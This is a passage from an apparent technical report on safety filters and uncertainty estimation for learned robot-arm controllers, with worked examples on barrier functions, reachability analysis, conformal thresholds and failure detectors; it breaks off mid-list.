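The filter leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 0.8 m/s to 0.6 m/s. At 0.3 m from the fixture, the cap is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero. An arm that always moves at the cap is 0.24 m from the fixture after one second and keeps approaching the 0.2 m limit without crossing it.

A higher gain allows a faster approach but requires harder braking. An arm that follows the cap has to decelerate at k·v, which is 1.2 m/s² at the start of this example. The arm in the connector cell can brake this hard, since it can stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, or 3.3 m/s². At a gain of 10 per second, an arm travelling at 1 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s², which it cannot do. The filter's update rate also limits the gain. If the filter updates ten times a second, a gain above 10 per second can carry the arm over the limit between two updates.

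For a complete arm, the filter searches for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition. If the equations of motion are linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a suitable h is often harder, especially when obstacles move. The speed at which an obstacle approaches the arm has to be subtracted from the cap. If the obstacle in the example were a worker walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s instead of a fixture, the cap would be 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 m/s, so the arm would have to back away at 1 m/s or more.

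### Keeping a stop available

At each step, a predictive filter looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's command, respects every limit and ends in a terminal set. This is a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as those where the robot is standing still, clear of the fixture. The robot executes only the first command, and then the filter plans again. If the filter finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the previous one into the terminal set.

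In the earlier example, where the arm is 0.5 m from the fixture, it can react and stop from 1 m/s within 0.25 m, which is less than the 0.3 m available. A predictive filter would therefore leave the arm at full speed, whereas the barrier function capped it at 0.6 m/s. The limits differ because the barrier's gain is a single cautious setting, while the predictive filter uses the arm's actual braking ability.

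Planning takes computing time. The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used on their simulated drone planned 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second. An average training step took 11.6 milliseconds with the filter and the accompanying changes to training, compared with 2.3 milliseconds without them. This fits within the 20 milliseconds between commands, but an engineer would need to know how long the slowest calculation takes. The plan must also be long enough for the machine to reach its terminal set, so a machine that brakes slowly needs a longer plan or a lower speed.

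### Reachable sets and arms near people

People are harder to model than fixtures because nobody can write equations for what a worker will do next. Reachability analysis avoids this problem by calculating every position a person could reach in a given time. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a safety filter based on this analysis for a policy that controls a six-joint arm.

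The policy chooses a new target position for the joints five times a second, and the filter runs 250 times a second. Each time, the filter takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. It places a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, around the space that each robot link would sweep through, and another around everywhere that each part of the person's body could be, assuming a top speed of 2 m/s. If no robot capsule touches a human one before the arm is at rest, the arm carries out the intended piece. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the filter approved one step earlier, so it always has a checked way of stopping. Each check takes 0.5 milliseconds.

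In simulation, the filter prevented every collision with a moving arm. Without it, the policy hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes when the arm had random targets. When the person stood in the direct path, the unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about 25 per cent later. A large penalty for collisions did not help. The simulated person replayed a single recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random shifts in position and timing. The tests are therefore limited evidence of performance, but the proof still covers any movement below the assumed speed.

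A filter that rules out all contact has to stop the robot often when people work close by. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) presents SARA shield, a filter that instead permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The filter applies a much lower energy limit if the arm could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it can't. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, which the researchers calculated for one contact point on their arm, these limits correspond to about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

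The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings beside a simulated arm with different safeguards. The table shows how much of its path the arm covered with each safeguard while holding a blunt tool, compared with running without safeguards.

| Safeguard | Path covered (%) | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
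| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8 | 0.09 |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 | 0.12 |
| Stop before any contact, with reachability analysis | 59.2 | 0.15 |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as possible trapping | 82.3 | 0.36 |
| SARA shield | 92.6 | 0.41 |

A real Schunk arm with a person working beside it covered 93.7 per cent of its path using SARA shield and 55.9 per cent using the filter that stops before any contact. Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded the corresponding limit.

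These are the strongest results here for a filter on a real arm near people, but the arm was making ordinary pick-and-place movements, so the experiments don't show how much the filter would reduce a learned policy's performance. For the force measurements, the researchers also entered the position of the body part by hand, so those tests did not include errors in detecting people.

Thumm and colleagues call the method certifiable, but a proof of the algorithm does not cover the computer and cameras it uses. If the filter served as a safety function, that hardware would also need to meet the required performance level. A builder can more easily add the filter to certified separation monitoring to make protective stops rarer.

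### Filtering during training

Engineers often add a safety filter only after training, so the policy then controls a machine that responds differently from the one it was trained on. The policy may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore used the filter during training as well. They subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, and they started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

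With all three changes, the simulated drone broke a limit in 0.22 per cent of training steps instead of 82.8 per cent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. The unfiltered policy needed 2.5 times as many steps as the filtered one to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250. Each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so training with the filter took roughly twice as long to reach that return in the simulator. On a real robot arm, movement takes up most of the time, so needing fewer steps would shorten training.

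The benefit to the finished policy was smaller. When both used the filter, the policy trained with it achieved an average return of 214, and the best policy trained with a fixed penalty instead achieved 210, a difference well within the spread between runs. On a real drone, they achieved 316 and 312. Training with the filter did much better than training with neither filter nor penalty, which gave 264 on the real drone.

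Thumm and Althoff found a larger effect in one of their experiments. A collision ended the episode, so the unfiltered policy rarely got past the person and never learned to reach its target. The filtered policy could continue the episode and learned to move around the person. With random targets, however, the filter slightly slowed learning, and both policies ended with a success rate of about 65 per cent.

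When a safety filter changes an action, the training program can record either the original action or its replacement alongside the resulting reward. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 m/s and the filter sends 0.6 m/s. If the algorithm can learn only from the current policy's actions, the program should record 0.8 and treat the filter as part of the machine. It can record 0.6 if the algorithm can learn from other controllers' behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues note that the program can also record both, with a penalty attached to the rejected action.

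A policy can come to depend on its filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, the return of one policy fell from 214 to 31. A policy with a tenfold higher penalty for corrections kept its average return of 211 without the filter but still broke limits. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) shows a related pattern in a simulated pendulum with a barrier function. Early in training, the pendulum moved to the edge of the safe region and the filter held it there, whereas the final policy quickly brought it upright. In a factory, anyone who changes the filter's settings should therefore test the policy's performance again, even if its weights have not changed.

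### What the guarantees assume

The proofs require a model that covers everything the real machine might do. The model can be simpler than the machine, but it must err on the side of caution. Suppose a heavier gripper reduces the connector arm's braking from 3.3 to 2 m/s². From 1 m/s, the arm then needs 0.35 m to react and stop, rather than 0.25 m. A predictive filter that still assumed 3.3 m/s² would approve that speed at 0.5 m from the fixture, and the arm would stop 5 cm inside the forbidden zone.

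Engineers cover the remaining differences with a bound on disturbances, such as friction or a gust of air, and the guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds that bound. For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.127 between prediction and reality. They set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations, because they regarded many of the large errors as outliers. This is a sensible choice for keeping a small drone flying, but the guarantee then covers most cases rather than all. A bound estimated from data can also be unreliable, because widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate for rare events, as Cheng found.

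Every filter also depends on correct perception. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system and assumed known limits on its error and delay. They mention laser scanners and depth cameras as alternatives for other settings. If a depth camera misses a hand behind a housing, the filter does not calculate the space that hand could reach and may approve a movement into it.

SARA shield's proof also assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. The energy limits cover only the arm's movement. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, twice what the filter allows the arm when a sharp edge contacts a free hand.

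Finally, there must always be a safe action to fall back on. For most arms, researchers choose stopping. In about 10 per cent of Thumm and Althoff's episodes with random targets, the simulated person walked into the arm after it had stopped. They count this as safe, in line with the rules for separation monitoring, but it would not be safe if the arm were holding a blade. SARA shield limits only the initial impact, so Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction that relieves the pressure on a trapped hand within a tenth of a second. Backing away can be better than stopping in such cases, if nobody is behind the arm.

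## Measuring how uncertain the controller is

A safety filter checks whether a command could lead to harm, but not whether the policy was trained for the situation. For example, it may approve every command while the policy pushes a connector into a type of housing that wasn't in its training data. To detect such situations, engineers can add an uncertainty estimator, which outputs a number that should rise when the policy's output is less trustworthy. The number can describe any of four things.

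| What is uncertain | Question in the connector cell | Common estimators |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Does this image resemble the training images? | Autoencoder, random network distillation |
| The predicted next state | Where will the tool be after this push? | Gaussian process, ensemble of models |
| The value of an action | How much return will this push bring? | Ensemble of critics, dropout, distributional value function |
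| The action | Would another trained policy choose the same push? | Votes in an ensemble, spread of sampled actions |

These measures can disagree. A glossy white housing makes the image unfamiliar even if every trained policy would choose the same correct push. If the arm can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the proposed actions differ widely even though both routes are safe.

### Disagreement between networks

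An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, with different starting weights and often different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, training pulls all the networks towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, their answers depend more on the starting weights and drift apart. For K critics with an average estimate of Q̄, the uncertainty about action a in state s is the variance

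Var[Q(s, a)] = (1/K) Σ (Q_k(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))².

Suppose five critics estimate the expected return of a familiar push as 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.014. For a rare connector, the estimates are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.26. This figure measures how much the estimates differ and does not mean a 26 per cent chance of failure.

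Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, describe a way to make the networks in an ensemble give different predictions where training data are missing. Engineers add a different fixed random function to each network's output, and training can compensate for it only where there are data. Many reinforcement learning programs already train several critics, so their disagreement takes little extra computation to measure. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses this disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations. With only two critics, however, the variance of their outputs is a crude measure of uncertainty.

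Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers can keep doing this at run time, pass the same input through the network, say, 30 times, and calculate the variance of the outputs. This saves training time but multiplies the computation at run time. The variance is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty because it also depends on the share of units the engineer chose to switch off, and it does not necessarily fall to zero as the training data grow.

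An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass by outputting the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. Training widens that distribution where there is little evidence. *SEVI* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning on a real robot that inserts USB plugs. The researchers trained the estimator on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recorded attempts from one region where failures occur, and tested each version on the same 50 other attempts. The estimated uncertainty fell as the training data grew, as epistemic uncertainty should, but the test covered only one region of one task.

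### Predicting the next state

A Gaussian process can predict how far the tool will move after a push. It combines earlier measurements, giving more weight to those taken under similar conditions. Engineers choose a similarity function k, which equals 1 for identical conditions and falls towards 0 as they differ. The variance of a prediction for new conditions x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k_*,

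where K contains the similarities between the earlier measurements, k_* their similarities to x, and σ_n² the variance of the measurement noise. The formula starts from full uncertainty and subtracts what the measurements explain.

With one noise-free measurement, the variance reduces to 1 − k². If k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance from the measurement and ℓ is 2 mm, the standard deviation is 0.47 at 1 mm and 0.99 at 4 mm, so the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty 4 mm away. If the engineer sets ℓ too large, the variance will be too low far from any data. For fixed settings, the variance depends only on where the measurements are, not on their values, so a surprising result does not raise it.

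Gaussian processes suit small problems with a few inputs, such as position and force. An exact calculation with 100,000 measurements needs a matrix of ten billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes at the usual precision. For larger problems, engineers can use an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state.

### Scoring unfamiliar images

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar images, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which maximises the evidence lower bound

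ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the image and z its code. The first term measures how well the image can be rebuilt from its code, and the second subtracts a penalty if the distribution of codes for that image is far from the expected one. The uncertainty score is the new image's ELBO divided by the highest ELBO among the training images. If the best training image scores −100 and the new one −300, the ratio is 3. The ratio is not a probability, but a higher ratio means a less familiar image, provided the ELBO values are negative.

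Random network distillation uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The distance between their outputs is the uncertainty score, which tends to be large for unfamiliar inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) feeds these networks the policy's internal summary of the image rather than the pixels, so image changes that don't affect the policy should have less effect on the score.

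### The spread of returns

An ordinary critic predicts the average return, while a distributional value function predicts several points of the return distribution. Suppose one push always returns 0.8, and another returns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.8, but the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.8 for the first push and 0 for the second.

This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, but the predicted distribution can be wrong in an unfamiliar state. Eilers and colleagues therefore point to ensemble quantile networks, in which each member predicts a distribution and disagreement between members indicates epistemic uncertainty. A single quantile network takes little more computation to run than an ordinary critic.

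### Calibration and alarm thresholds

If an estimator outputs probabilities, engineers can check its calibration by comparing them with what happened. Among insertions given a 90 per cent chance of success, about 90 per cent should succeed. However, an estimator that always outputs the cell's average success rate would pass this check without distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. The Brier score takes both calibration and this distinction into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

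In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) extend this score to estimates that a robot updates during an attempt. They show that the value function minimises the extended score when the outcome is either success or failure. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for everything else and no discounting, the expected return that the value function gives is the probability of success. Engineers can therefore train the estimate like a critic, using the next step's value to correct the current one. Training this way improved calibration on both simulated and real-robot data.

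Many estimators output only a score, and engineers must decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded runs. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, an engineer sorts the scores of n successful runs from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 runs and an α of 10 per cent, this is the 46th-lowest score. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent.

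A lower false-alarm rate requires more recorded runs. With ten, a new successful run has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding even the highest recorded score. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 runs, and 1 per cent requires 99. Engineers can also let the threshold vary during a run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets it at the average score for each moment plus a margin based on the largest deviation in each recorded run. The paper calls the resulting false-alarm rate approximate because the calculation omits the correction for small samples. Engineers can use the same method to calculate an error margin for a predicted state, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes.

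The guarantee covers false alarms on successful runs, not missed failures. To bound missed failures, engineers would need recorded failures that resemble future ones. The guarantee is also an average across successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the connector cell would have about 144 false alarms per shift, and all of them could occur with the same type of connector.

### A warehouse vehicle with new obstacles

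Schmoeller Roza and colleagues at Siemens and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested the autoencoder score in a simulated warehouse, where a vehicle had to reach a wooden pallet without hitting walls or obstacles. A conventional planner and controller proposed the vehicle's speed and turning rate, and the policy could override them. The policy received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and the positions of the vehicle and the pallet. It earned 100 points for reaching the pallet and lost 100 for hitting an obstacle, 10 for running out of time, and 0.1 for each step that departed from the proposed movement.

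The researchers trained the autoencoder on 20,000 images of the warehouse with familiar obstacles. It rebuilt these obstacles clearly but blurred the unfamiliar green ones and got their colour or shape wrong. They then ran the policy among the green obstacles for 10,000 steps, or about 70 episodes, and scored the last state of each episode.

Some crashes had high scores and others had low ones, but very few episodes without a crash had high scores. In a repeat of the test with familiar obstacles, the scores were much lower and more consistent. The study links unfamiliar obstacles to high scores, but it did not set an alarm threshold or report a detection rate, so it does not show how reliable an alarm would be.

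In the low-scoring crashes, the autoencoder may have missed the new obstacle, the vehicle may have hit a wall, or the policy may have been poorly trained even for familiar obstacles. The researchers did not separate these cases, though they say this is necessary to judge the detector. They scored only the final state, so the results don't show whether a warning would come early enough to brake. The autoencoder also could not fully reproduce the floor's texture, which would matter if the danger were an oil patch or a crack.

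### Votes in a grid world

Eilers and colleagues measured missed hazards, although in a much simpler environment. They trained each policy in an ensemble for a million steps on a 10-by-10 grid with ten obstacles, where it could move up, down, left or right. They then added a type of obstacle that had not appeared in training.

Actions such as "up" and "left" can't be averaged, so the estimator counts how many policies vote for each action. Suppose an ensemble of ten policies chooses among four actions. If all ten choose "up", the vote counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 18.75. If they split 3, 3, 2 and 2, the variance is 0.25. A low variance in the counts therefore means high uncertainty, unlike a low variance among critics.

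Equally good actions cause false alarms. When the goal lies diagonally up and to the right, moving "up" or "right" leads to an equally short path, so the votes might split 5, 5, 0 and 0 even though neither move is dangerous. The variance then drops to 6.25, as it would in an unfamiliar situation.

To correct for this, the estimator replaces the unknown obstacle with a familiar one in the same square and counts the votes again. It then subtracts the variance of the vote counts with the unknown obstacle from the variance with the familiar one. If the votes split 5, 5, 0 and 0 both times, the difference is zero and the estimator raises no alarm. If they split 5, 5, 0 and 0 with the familiar obstacle but 3, 3, 2 and 2 with the unknown one, the difference is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, and the estimator raises an alarm.

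The researchers tested every combination of positions for the policy and the unknown obstacle. They assumed that an alarm always leads to a safe detour and tuned both estimators to similar false-alarm rates.

| | No estimator | Plain vote count | Corrected vote count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a missed hazard | 0.0416 | 0.00386 | 0.00245 |
| Average probability of a false alarm | – | 11.5% | 11.2% |

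In the study's table, the plain vote count reduced missed hazards by a factor of about 11, and the correction reduced them by a further factor of 1.6, for a total factor of 17. The study's text gives about 1.75 for the correction and about 20 in total, and the discrepancy is not explained.

The correction has a serious weakness, because it can replace an unknown object only if the object's location is given. In the grid, the researchers supplied the location. In a real cell, software would have to find the object in a camera image and produce a convincing image with a familiar object in its place. Finding unknown objects reliably would already solve much of the detection problem. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar comparison to future work.

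The numbers also depend on how the researchers counted correct alarms. They accepted any alarm within a box around the unknown obstacle, and they adjusted the size of that box along with the other settings. The plain ensemble's improvement is large enough to be encouraging, but these rates apply only to the grid. The researchers also use the results in an assurance argument, which needs evidence from more realistic tests.

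### Failure detectors on real arms

More recent studies test detectors on real robot arms. Most of the policies they tested came from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the detectors could work for either. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

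*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on a two-armed robot. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) used a UR10e arm and monitored relationships between pairs of objects, such as a gripper and a cup. Both detectors, like Römer and colleagues' detector, learned only from successful runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also used failures, and trained its detector to predict what the next movements would lead to.

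| Study | Real tasks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Folding a towel, cleaning up a spill | About 74% on average |
| Römer and colleagues | Folding a rope, pushing a chair | 85%, 96% |
| Schneider and colleagues | Placing an object, pouring, setting a cup upright | 73.4% overall |
| Liu and colleagues | Folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | 71%, 90%, 80% |

The figure from Xu and colleagues makes the method look better than it would in a plant, because it averages the best score in each setting, and a plant would have to choose one score in advance. The tasks also differ too much for a direct ranking.

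Comparisons within a study are more informative, and they suggest that detectors transfer poorly. Römer and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only if the input looks unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered. Across their five tasks, three of them simulated, it caught 91 per cent of failures. When Schneider and colleagues applied the same method to a different policy, it caught only 4 or 10 per cent, depending on how they condensed the policy's internal features. They set the thresholds using human demonstrations rather than the policy's own runs, which may have contributed to the drop.

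Schneider and colleagues' own detector caught 79 of 135 failures (58.5 per cent) and raised false alarms in 5 of 43 successful runs (11.6 per cent). With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 4 to 25 per cent. They had deliberately made the tests difficult by moving objects and adding unrelated ones.

Such a detector would be hard to use in a cell that already works well. At 99 per cent success, the connector cell has 29 failures per shift. With the rates above, the detector would catch 17 of them and raise about 330 false alarms, so only one alarm in 20 would be real. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more as the policy improves.

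Some reported results leave out false alarms. This makes detection rates hard to judge, because a detector that raised an alarm in every run would catch every failure. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel, which combines a check for inconsistent actions with a model that interprets images and text, detected over 97 per cent of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks.

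Detectors can also respond too late. In simulated tasks, *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent accuracy with an average detection time of 47 per cent of the maximum run length. In a 15-second insertion, that would be about seven seconds in, possibly after the pins have bent.

### Computing time at the control rate

A policy that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each decision, including the uncertainty estimate. Liu and colleagues measured average times on a data-centre graphics processor, using a large general robot model as the policy.

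| Computation | Time, including the policy where needed (ms) |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 67 |
| SAFE, which reads the policy's internal features | 67 |
| Random network distillation | 83 |
| ReAP's prediction of the next movements' outcome | 81 |
| ReAP's check of the current image, without the policy | 10 |
| Römer and colleagues' combined method | 225 |
| Diff-DAgger, which evaluates the policy's training error | 776 |

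*SAFE* (2025) adds almost no computing time because it uses features the policy has already calculated, but it needs recorded failures for training. Sampling many actions is slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for a method that samples 256 action sequences. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels almost a metre and a half in that time. Their own score took about 0.04 seconds or less. The slower methods may still suit policies that plan a longer sequence of movements at once.

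Using several critics to estimate uncertainty is more practical when the policy is small. Five critics of the size used in Stranghöner and colleagues' connector robot add little computation if they share one image-processing network. However, an error in that network affects all five, so they may produce similar wrong estimates.

### Confident errors, harmless novelty and changed conditions

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are correct when they learned from the same data. If every training image shows connectors with straight pins, all the critics may give a high value to inserting one with bent pins. A novelty score can also miss a small difference that matters. Schneider and colleagues warn that slight errors in an object's position can look like normal variation, and that their detector cannot detect contact forces. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes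 followed simple signals more closely than the camera images, such as whether the gripper was open.

Different estimators also miss different faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine types of anomaly in a simulated moon lander controlled by a learned policy. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A score based on how common a state was in training worked best for a stuck actuator. A model that predicts the next state worked best for changed dynamics, but it reacted slowly. A builder should therefore test a detector on the faults expected in the cell, including delayed sensor data, which was difficult to assess in the benchmark.

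Harmless novelty causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Schneider and colleagues' detector normally ignores relationships that are unimportant at the current stage of the task. Without this restriction, it caught 86 per cent of failures but raised false alarms in 70 per cent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues' detector caught every failure when either of its two scores could trigger an alarm, but it also flagged 95 per cent of successful runs. Requiring both scores to trigger an alarm reduced false alarms to 35 per cent, but the detector then missed 9 per cent of failures.

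The false-alarm rate of 35 per cent is higher than the nominal rates of 1 to 10 per cent that the researchers had set, but this doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee. They used the threshold with the best results, which varies over time in a way that their proof doesn't cover. With a threshold that the proof does cover, false alarms fell to 16 per cent and hits to 72 per cent. The tests also included deliberately changed conditions, to which the guarantee does not apply.

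Conformal prediction requires the new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the probability of a set of runs doesn't depend on their order. Wear and sensor drift break this condition, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns for a two-armed robot. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel at the start or used one of a new colour in their real-robot tests, thresholds from the original conditions made most detectors too sensitive, and some flagged nearly every successful run. New thresholds from successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but plant staff can record such runs only after they have noticed the change.

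*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper from another field, proves that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, the error rate rises by at most ρ. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a ρ of 10 per cent, the actual rate could reach 15 per cent. Engineers can raise the threshold to compensate, but they need to know how large the change might be, and more failures go undetected at a higher threshold.

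The safety system can itself cause the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins can alter how robots move and so invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. If a builder makes the arm in the connector cell slow down when uncertainty is high, they should record new runs with the slowdown active and recheck the threshold. They should also do this after retraining the policy.

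### Does the probability of novelty limit the risk?

Schmoeller Roza and colleagues suggest that an uncertainty estimate could provide an upper limit on risk. If a state has a 30 per cent probability of being out-of-distribution, they argue, the risk of a failure caused by such a shift should be below 30 per cent. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes:

P(novel and failure) = P(novel) × P(failure | novel) ≤ P(novel).

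If the policy fails in half of all novel situations, the risk in this example is 15 per cent. The limit excludes failures in familiar situations, which need separate evidence.

Obtaining the 30 per cent is harder. The autoencoder's ratio is not a probability, even when rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the researchers did for their charts. A conformal threshold does not provide the number either. If only 5 per cent of successful runs exceed the threshold, a run above it is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to be novel.

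That probability also depends on how common novelty is. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of novel images and wrongly flags 10 per cent of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is novel, a flagged image has a 0.9 per cent probability of being novel. If a new supplier makes half of the images novel, the probability rises to 90 per cent. An estimator calibrated before the change would still output 0.9 per cent, so the supposed upper limit would be too low by a factor of 100.

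The limit also applies to a single state, while an insertion can have 150 steps. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of being novel, 78 per cent of full-length attempts would include at least one novel state. But the steps are not independent. A white housing, for example, stays white throughout the attempt, so the chance for the whole attempt could be much closer to 1 per cent. Engineers should therefore estimate novelty for complete attempts.

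Even a correct limit may be too loose for a safety function. At the connector cell's pace, a builder who relied on it alone to meet performance level d would need the probability of a novel situation to be below one in 360 million per insertion. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours of operation without a novel situation.

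## Building uncertainty into training and safety filters

An uncertainty estimate can improve a safety filter, although it is not reliable enough to perform a safety function alone. A single fixed bound on the model's error has to cover the worst conditions, so the robot works as if those conditions always applied. An estimate that varies with the situation lets the filter use a narrow margin where the model has plenty of data and a wide one where it has little.

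Engineers can widen the filter's margin by the size of the possible error, have the filter check a set of plausible futures, or train it to avoid situations that the model's training data doesn't cover.

### Widening the margin

In the earlier barrier calculation, the arm was 0.5 m from a fixture, had to stay at least 0.2 m away and could approach at up to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. Suppose the obstacle is instead a trolley that can roll towards the arm at up to 0.2 m/s, and the camera can misjudge its distance by up to 0.1 m.

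The trolley may be 0.1 m closer than it looks, so the filter first reduces the margin from 0.3 to 0.2 m, which lowers the cap to 0.4 m/s. The trolley's own movement also closes the gap, so the filter then subtracts its top speed:

2 × (0.3 − 0.1) − 0.2 = 0.2 m/s.

The arm also has to stop sooner, because its cap reaches zero at a measured distance of 0.4 m rather than 0.2 m. If it gets any closer, it must back away. It therefore can't reach a part 0.3 m from the trolley until someone improves the sensor or bolts the trolley to the floor.

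If the margin varies with the estimated error, the robot can regain some of this speed. If the camera is accurate to 0.02 m in good light, the speed cap rises to 2 × (0.3 − 0.02) − 0.2 = 0.36 m/s, and the filter needs the full 0.1 m margin only where the view is poor.

Most estimators output a standard deviation instead of a maximum error, so someone has to decide how many standard deviations the safety margin should cover. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 cm, a margin of 10 cm covers 2.5 standard deviations. The trolley will be closer than the margin allows in 0.6 per cent of measurements. At ten independent measurements a second, that would happen about every 16 seconds. It would usually do no harm, because the arm is seldom at its limit, but the filter's guarantee no longer holds at every moment.

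### Margins from recorded errors

Conformal prediction can set this margin from the errors between predicted and actual positions in past runs, without assuming that those errors are normally distributed. With 19 runs, setting the margin to the largest error gives 95 per cent coverage.

This covers a single prediction, whereas a filter that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 to hold. If each holds with a probability of 95 per cent and the errors are independent, all 20 hold in only 36 per cent of plans. The errors are rarely independent, so engineers use the union bound, which works however they are related:

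P(at least one miss) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀.

At 5 per cent per step, the sum is 100 per cent and the bound guarantees nothing. At 0.25 per cent per step, the sum is 5 per cent. Coverage of 99.75 per cent at each step therefore gives at least 95 per cent over the whole plan.

The stricter level needs at least 399 recorded runs instead of 19, and usually a wider margin. A method that needs fewer runs divides each step's error by the usual error size at that step, then keeps only the largest result from each run. Calibrating this number covers the whole plan at once, so 19 runs are again enough for 95 per cent.

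Neither method works well for rare events. A shift in the connector cell has up to 432,000 steps. To be 95 per cent sure that the margins hold at every step, the union bound requires a miss probability of about one in 8.6 million per step. Calibrating each step to that level would take 8.6 million recorded insertions, or 12 years of production at 250 shifts a year. Conformal margins can reduce damage to parts, but they can't be used to show that an injury is rare enough.

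The filter also selects which predictions the robot acts on. It accepts some plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe and rejects others that the model wrongly predicts to be unsafe, so the model's errors on accepted plans can be worse than those in the recordings. Recording new runs with the filter switched on helps, but a filter that searches for the best plan will keep finding the plans that the model overrates most unless the search is constrained.

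### Keeping every plausible future safe

A predictive safety filter normally plans with equations of motion and a fixed error bound. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, replace the equations with an ensemble of five neural networks that learn from data. They call the filter UPSi. Each network predicts the average next state and how widely random disturbances will scatter it. At every step, the filter works as follows:

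1. It separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The scatter that the networks predict is aleatoric, and the disagreement between their averages is epistemic.
2. It predicts a set of possible states for each future step, starting from a single point and growing as disturbances accumulate.
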